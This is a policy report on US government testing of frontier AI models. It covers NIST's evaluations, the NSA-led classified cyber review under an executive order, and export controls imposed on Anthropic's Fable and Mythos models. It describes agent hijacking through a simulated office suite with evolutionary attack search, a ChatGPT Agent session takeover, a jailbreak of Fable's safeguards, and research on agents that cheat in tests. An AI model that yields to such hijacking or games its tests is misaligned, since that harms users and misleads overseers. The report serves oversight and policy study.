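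A Scale executive told FedScoop that a good test needs questions the models have never seen, because models learn questions that are widely distributed. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but outsiders must then trust whoever wrote them. Scale has ties to the industry, since Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the American and British institutes don't use standardized methods, according to the business magazine Raconteur. This creates extra work for a company that has to prepare for both. But if the two institutes ran identical tests, they would miss the same things, so agreeing on how to report results seems more useful than agreeing on every test question.

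### The test runs

For a simple benchmark, staff put questions to the model and score the answers. Testing an agent takes more work. Staff give the model tools, such as a command line, and it repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next. Staff also limit how much text it may process, measured in tokens (word fragments). They can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or stopping it too early.

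To study hijacking, the Center built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Its automated attack system uses evolutionary search, which means it tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. Staff can then measure how much effort it takes to break a model. NIST explains that a fixed list of known attacks often makes models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

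Scoring an agent is also difficult. In América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the November Associated Press story, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. He says earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so a tester who doesn't look at every step can miss an enormous mistake. The Center's research on agents that cheat in tests addresses a similar problem, because a cheating agent also gets a good final score. According to the same story, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

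### Feedback and publication

After testing, staff give their findings to the developer, who decides what to change. The best public example is from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about their work with the Center and the British institute. According to NIST (2025), the companies described "concrete security improvements" that followed from the Center's research and evaluations. The news site CyberScoop reported that the government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. OpenAI wrote that the Center had found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed the problem within one business day.

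This is about as well as the voluntary system can work. The weakness was specific and easy to fix, and the company had strong reasons to fix it. If the Center found that a company's new model gives too much help with biological weapons, persuading the company to act would be much harder, because the remedy might be to delay the launch. There is no public case of the Center persuading a company to act on such a finding by itself.

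A result can reach the public in two ways. The developer can describe it in the system card, the document on tests and risks that companies publish with a new model. The government can also publish it if the Center's superiors agree and the memorandum allows it, but it has rarely done so for American models. NIST's June 2026 list of the Center's news shows four reports on particular models. Two, both from late 2024, are about American models tested before release, and the other two are about DeepSeek.

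The list may be incomplete, but if it is roughly right, the Center had already gone about a year and a half without publishing a full report on an American model when officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026. During that time, its reports included American models only for comparison with Chinese ones.

### What the published evaluations found

The last published pre-deployment test of an American model was of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested o1 jointly and published their results on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after the model's release. They examined its capabilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

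The US institute tested o1 on 40 hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, while the best of the earlier models solved 35%. The improvement was modest, at four challenges, and o1 may have seen some solutions in training because the challenges were public. The US and UK institutes called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. Their report did not assess whether o1 was safe to release.

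The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was broader. The Center compared the Chinese models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Besides the results on hijacking, jailbreaking and party narratives, NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber operations, and that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. All the hijackings took place in a simulated environment, so they show that DeepSeek's models were easier to mislead, but not how often this happens to real users.

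In April 2026 the Center tested a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were not public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is the most informative of the published reports because it explains how staff turned many test scores into a single comparison. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the benchmarks, followed by the overall score.

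| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
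| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model is expected to succeed half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Staff estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

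Staff then compared the score with those of older models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so the report estimated a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 close to American models only two months old. Both sets of measurements can be accurate, because V4 did about as well as the American models on the mathematics tests, or better than some of them, and fell behind mainly in hacking and on the two tests that weren't public.

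The Center's choice of tests is easier to defend than DeepSeek's. Staff settled on the tests before they saw the results, and developers can't train their models on the unpublished questions. Staff also reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek reported, to check that they had set the model up correctly. But the Center's single overall figure weights the five fields equally, and a different weighting would produce a different lag. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because staff ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and inferred its results on the rest. And because PortBench isn't public, nobody outside the Center can repeat that test.

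The cost result had reversed since 2025. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that staff considered comparable in both price and performance, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is some evidence that the Center publishes its measurements even when they are unfavorable to American companies. But the report has no findings on hijacking, jailbreaking or Communist Party narratives, although the Center had tested all three the year before. NIST released the report on 1 May, so the lack of propaganda findings that Khanna complained about in August predates the reported instruction to stop publishing.

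The Kimi K3 assessment in July was narrower, but its tests were closer to a real attack. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, to measure how far a model gets in turning a known weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable models.

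NIST cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a path for the attacker. Kimi K3 could therefore probably attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in, but the test doesn't show that it could break into a well-run company. The estimate of its overall cyber ability is also less certain than those for the other models, because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

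### What "more than 40 evaluations" means

The figure of 40 in the Center's May announcement may cover more than pre-release tests, because the sentence before it also mentions "post-deployment assessment and other research". NIST says only that the 40 included advanced models that were still unreleased.

It also does not explain what counts as one evaluation. A test of one model for cyber, biological and chemical risks could count as one evaluation or three. The overall scores in the DeepSeek V4 report came from a comparison of 35 models, so the Center could reach 40 evaluations quickly if it counted each model it had run through a set of benchmarks.

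The number makes it likely that testing had become routine and that developers kept handing over unreleased models after the change of administration. It doesn't show how early the Center got the models, how thorough the tests were, or how often a company changed something as a result. Too few reports are public for readers to work this out. The Center could publish yearly totals of models tested before release, weaknesses reported and weaknesses fixed, which would answer much of this without revealing any company's secrets.

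### The missing credit in system cards

Outsiders can also check the Center's work through the companies' system cards. In the recent ones that Transformer looked at, the companies credit findings to the British institute but not to the Center. The Center is not known to have replied publicly.

Confidentiality could explain this, since the memoranda provide for private sharing of results. But OpenAI and Anthropic still credited the Center in September 2025, and the British institute also reports findings to companies privately. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described both institutes as helping companies find and repair vulnerabilities. Secrecy better explains why system cards would omit any findings from the Center's classified tests, which companies could not publish.

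The British institute may also find more simply because it is much larger. It has been quick to publish, too. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, the institute was the only non-American government body to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Center has published no comparable report.

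The system cards probably reflect a real difference in output, made larger by American secrecy, but they do not show that the Center found nothing. The 2025 posts show that it can find serious weaknesses, though both institutes did the work the companies described.

### The Center and the Information Technology Laboratory

The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), a much older part of NIST than the Center, has its own program for measuring and evaluating AI systems. On 27 July 2026, four days after the Kimi K3 assessment, ITL launched a testing platform called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE).

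The platform connects people who have data with people who have models (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on the hidden data, and both sides learn how well it performed and how it compares with other models. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

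NIST describes AITE in terms of performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety analysis. A hospital laboratory might use AITE to see which model reads its images most accurately. The Center tries to determine how much damage a frontier model could do, or how it compares with China's best models. It works with the few developers whose models matter most and does not publish most of its results.

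The line is less clear in guidance. The Center has drafted guidelines on automated evaluations of AI models. In August, NIST asked for comments on another draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which it presents on ITL's program page. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework sets out a four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests. The Center's draft focuses on running automated tests reliably, and the framework focuses on choosing tests that fit an organization's purpose. A federal agency evaluating a chatbot would still need to read both.

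ITL also still works on trust in AI, the subject that the Center lost in 2025. Its program page lists this as part of its mission, and one of its projects, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, studies the positive and negative effects of AI systems in use. Much of the work on trustworthy AI that Congress requires of NIST therefore belongs to ITL, while the Center concentrates on national security. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST and, for now, the Center, can change this division of work himself.

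## The classified review of models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a second review of unreleased models, separate from the Center's (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The review covers models that are unusually good at hacking, so it excludes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking. The deciding official is the director of the NSA, the Pentagon's agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking.

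### Who does what

Section 3 of the order gave three department heads 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult three other officials. The table lists each official's role, using "advises" for the order's phrase "in consultation with".

| Official | Benchmark, threshold and framework | Deciding that a model is covered |
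|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the treasury | Develops | – |
| Secretary of war, through the NSA director | Develops | NSA director determines |
| Secretary of homeland security, through the CISA director | Develops | CISA director advises |
| White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director | Advises | National cyber director advises |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
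| Secretary of commerce, through the NIST director | Advises | – |

The last column depends on an ambiguous sentence. The order directs the departments to "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as covered, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Under a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray and most other commentators assume that the director decides on each model, which is probably what the White House meant.

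Commerce has a weak position on either reading. It is listed as an adviser on the benchmark and the framework, but not on the determination. The order does not mention the Center. The NIST director can ask the Center's staff for help, and he has been running the Center himself since July, but the order does not require the other departments to use the Center's tests.

The order also doesn't say which agency receives a model. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", so the Center could do some of the testing if the NSA agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the order to members of Congress, notes that the roles in technical work such as building the benchmark are unclear, and that the order came with no new money.

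Treasury and CISA are involved because of their other tasks. Treasury leads a clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA, through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA is to help other agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is meant to let defenders use models that find security holes before attackers can use them.

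### From the benchmark to the release

The process starts with the benchmark, whose contents are secret. Its tasks presumably resemble those in published tests, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack. A model that scores above a set threshold is a covered frontier model. The threshold is also secret, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not find out how close its model came to the threshold.

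A developer can ask for a determination of whether a model is covered while still working on it. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how officials may use what they learn. The developer and the government also jointly choose trusted partners, which get early access to the model.

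Suppose a company plans to release an imaginary model in March 2027. Its calendar might look like this:

- **4 January:** The company asks whether the model is covered and lets the NSA run the benchmark.
- **22 January:** The NSA director determines that it is.
- **30 January:** The company opens the model to government testers.
- **1 March:** A bank and a power company, both trusted partners, get the model and start looking for holes in their own software.
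- **22 March:** The company releases the model to the public.

Only the interval between 30 January and 1 March comes from the order, and it is a maximum. The order's 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as ending with the public release. The order sets no time between the two releases.

It also sets no deadline for the determination. If the NSA director did not decide until 20 February, the company would have to choose between nine days of government testing and a later launch. The government also needs some access before the 30 days begin, because someone has to run the benchmark before the director can decide. In this example, the government could have worked with the model for eight weeks by 1 March. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider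 whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, but the delay could be longer.

If the testers find on 25 February that the model can take over a power station's control system without help, they can warn the company and ask it to wait, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. Two weeks before the signing, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft put off deciding what to do about a model that failed its vetting, and the signed order doesn't settle this either.

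### The draft Trump refused to sign

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. By then the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were quarreling over who should test models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

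Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May, with technology executives standing by. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying in. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned Trump that morning. An unnamed official said Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

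Sacks reportedly relayed concerns from the AI industry. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, describes a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly spoke to Trump (The Washington Times, 2026). But OpenAI reportedly supported the draft (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

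Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that the order could have become "a blocker" in the race with China. This explanation fits the accounts of Sacks's call, but nobody has said on the record which argument persuaded him.

He signed a revised version privately 12 days later. It cut the government's maximum period of access before release to partners from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also changed Commerce's role, but accounts of that change conflict. BGR says the draft named only the NIST director and the final text put the commerce secretary above him. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the draft named the secretary and the final text added the NIST director. In the signed version, NIST's advice goes through Lutnick's department.

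The June order kept the May draft's classified benchmark, the NSA's role and the trusted partners. Cooksey concluded that Sacks may have won the delay but "lost the war". That seems right, because a company that feared the May draft had nearly the same reasons to fear the June order.

### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) of the order addresses that fear by providing that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits before anyone develops or releases a model. *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, calls this an explicit prohibition, but the clause is narrower. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

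Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that felt pressured into asking for permission therefore couldn't sue for a breach of section 3(c). It could still argue that the government lacked any statutory power to stop the release. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the order invokes no statute that would support licensing.

Lawyers who still expect the review to have binding effects mostly expect them to come from indirect pressure. Ropes & Gray argues that a voluntary scheme with many participants tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. If all but one of the large developers submitted their models, and criminals then used the remaining developer's model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask why that developer had skipped the review. The firm adds that the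 government wrote the criteria without public notice and comment, the usual procedure for federal rules, so companies had no formal chance to object.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing. But in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that secret benchmarks and federal determinations could become a gatekeeping regime that favors established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage.

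Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that the NSA can apply the label even if a developer refuses access, using a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). That is true of a model on public sale, but for an unreleased one the NSA depends on the company's cooperation, as the Center does.

The best evidence of pressure comes from the weeks after the signing. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing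 System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, treats these events as licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, took the same view before OpenAI received clearance.

They are right that OpenAI was under pressure. It wanted to launch, the government asked it not to, and it complied. But the framework didn't exist yet, and officials were asking for more than the order describes. The order describes access for testers and no limit on customers. The pressure probably came more from what Commerce had just done to Anthropic than from anything in section 3. If so, a clearer disclaimer in the order would have made little difference.

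### The framework since August

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official still would not say what was in the framework, explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

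The next day White House staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organizations would be trusted partners, or whether any allied government could be one.

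At the meetings, the White House told developers the program would leave out open-weight models. That same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Leaving these models out spares their developers a delay, but it is hard to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the parameters, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

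On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that there were many conversations with frontier developers. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

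The government saw some models before their release that summer. It worked with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they don't show how it works in practice. No developer or agency appears to have said publicly since then that a particular model met the threshold or went through the 30-day review. This could be because the reviews are secret or because the program has barely begun.

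*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, had sued federal agencies to get the text of the undisclosed framework. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear, such as which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

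There is no sign that the framework has been published since. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met six technology companies to set deadlines for internal controls and outside auditors under a separate voluntary accord. The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gave those deadlines but apparently did not mention publishing the framework.

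### The case for the NSA, and for a second opinion

The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking ability. Its staff break into foreign networks and help defend American military ones, so they know what a dangerous attack looks like and which flaws adversaries are likely to use. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has also experimented with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

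There are also good reasons for some secrecy. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the main use of the review is to give the government a head start in cyber offense and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway.

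That head start also gives the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency wants to use capable models for espionage, and it can use a flaw that a model finds in foreign software only until someone fixes it. A developer or a bank would usually want the flaw fixed at once. The NSA director also leads Cyber Command, the military's force for network operations, according to a nominee for the job in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Nothing public suggests that the NSA has misused the review, but outsiders would have no way of finding out.

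The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes the more general criticism that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch a mistake. Although three departments develop the benchmark together, the criticism holds because the NSA is the only agency involved that both helps write the test and makes the final decision.

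Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research centers, which are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MITRE's national security center, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, works similarly.

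Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, and 30 days is already short. A harder problem is that these centers depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They could usefully catch a badly designed test or a wrong score, but they would be in a poor position to object if the NSA wanted to keep a finding to itself.

The second half of the proposal is easier to carry out. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. At present, a hospital group or a small power company can't tell whether it qualifies, and a company can't tell why a rival got a powerful model first. The criteria don't need to reveal anything about the classified tests.

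Part of the threshold could also be public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export controls, for which the government has long published limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number than key length is, because a model's skill depends partly on the tools and time it gets. With a rough public screen, developers would still know when to ask for a determination, and the NSA could keep the test questions secret.

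## Export controls on AI models

Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, his administration forced a commercial AI model off the market for the first time. It did so under an export law, by sending a letter to a single company.

### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. If BIS requires a license for an item, nobody may export it without the bureau's permission.

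Shipping a machine abroad is an export, and so is emailing controlled plans for it to someone abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, a chip maker in Texas that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

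Whether export controls apply to an AI model depends largely on what the foreign person receives. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit the law best. But a customer who uses a model online doesn't receive the weights. The model's answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. It is much less clear that access to the running model is an export.

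BIS had long taken the view that remote use of software was not subject to export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that take this view. They cover cloud software whose users receive no technology or source code, and they are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to remote use. Its passage suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

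Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates a reply from Commerce that access to a model could give away the technology itself, because someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

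### License requirements by letter

BIS usually imposes a control by publishing a rule. It can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs a license, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

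The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve a letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

A company has few ways to contest a letter. It can apply for a license, but the requirement stays in force while the application is pending. It can also appeal to the under secretary under part 756 of the regulations. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, however, so the company would have had to ask Kessler, his subordinate, to overrule him. Suing is also difficult, because the act exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute under which judges review federal agencies (50 U.S.C. 4821). A challenger therefore mostly has to argue that the department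 exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's most capable models to find and fix security vulnerabilities.

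Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

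Most of what is known about Friday's discussions also comes from unnamed people. Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about noon and reached him a little over an hour later. Three calls followed, and Lutnick and Kessler joined at least some of them. Officials urged Amodei to withdraw Fable, and he answered that the bypass was narrow and the safeguards were sound. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had been consulted about Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

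A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks publicly gave the administration's side, writing that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the administration then acted reluctantly.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The company couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

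Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That risk was the letter's stated reason. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

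The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to get around. An earlier dispute over access to Mythos may explain it better. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the administration had approved 111 organizations to use an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which quotes Wired, identifies the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This account rests on unnamed sources, but it fits the letter's stated reason better than Amazon's discovery does.

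The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the discovery was. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". On 12 June Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. But it said every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The government had Amazon's findings and could have tried the same comparison, but it doesn't seem to have published anything that contradicts Anthropic's results.

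### The return of the models

On 14 June, nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives published an open letter asking the government to revoke the order. They argued that any model meant to write secure code needs to be able to do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, welcomed the order. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic.

Commerce and Cairncross's office held technical meetings with Anthropic on Monday. Chris Fall, then the Center's head, helped lead them, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. One of the two had earlier been among the officials who pushed hardest for Fable's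 withdrawal.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which ended the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted and off the market for another four days.

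Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day. His letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including those of future models, and to report malicious activity.

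Anthropic said that, as part of the settlement, it had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing of these models.

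Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). His letters removed the license requirement rather than granting a license, although "approve" suggests licensing. The department could impose the requirement again with another letter. Legion's lawsuit could have tested whether that would be legal, but removing the requirement probably left the court with little to decide, and no ruling seems to have followed.

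### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. In an announcement that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and told officials who the partners were. The government had asked for the limited release, which OpenAI called a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

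The wide release followed on 9 July, after the administration's "green light". No public document shows what officials examined in those 13 days or what would have led them to refuse approval.

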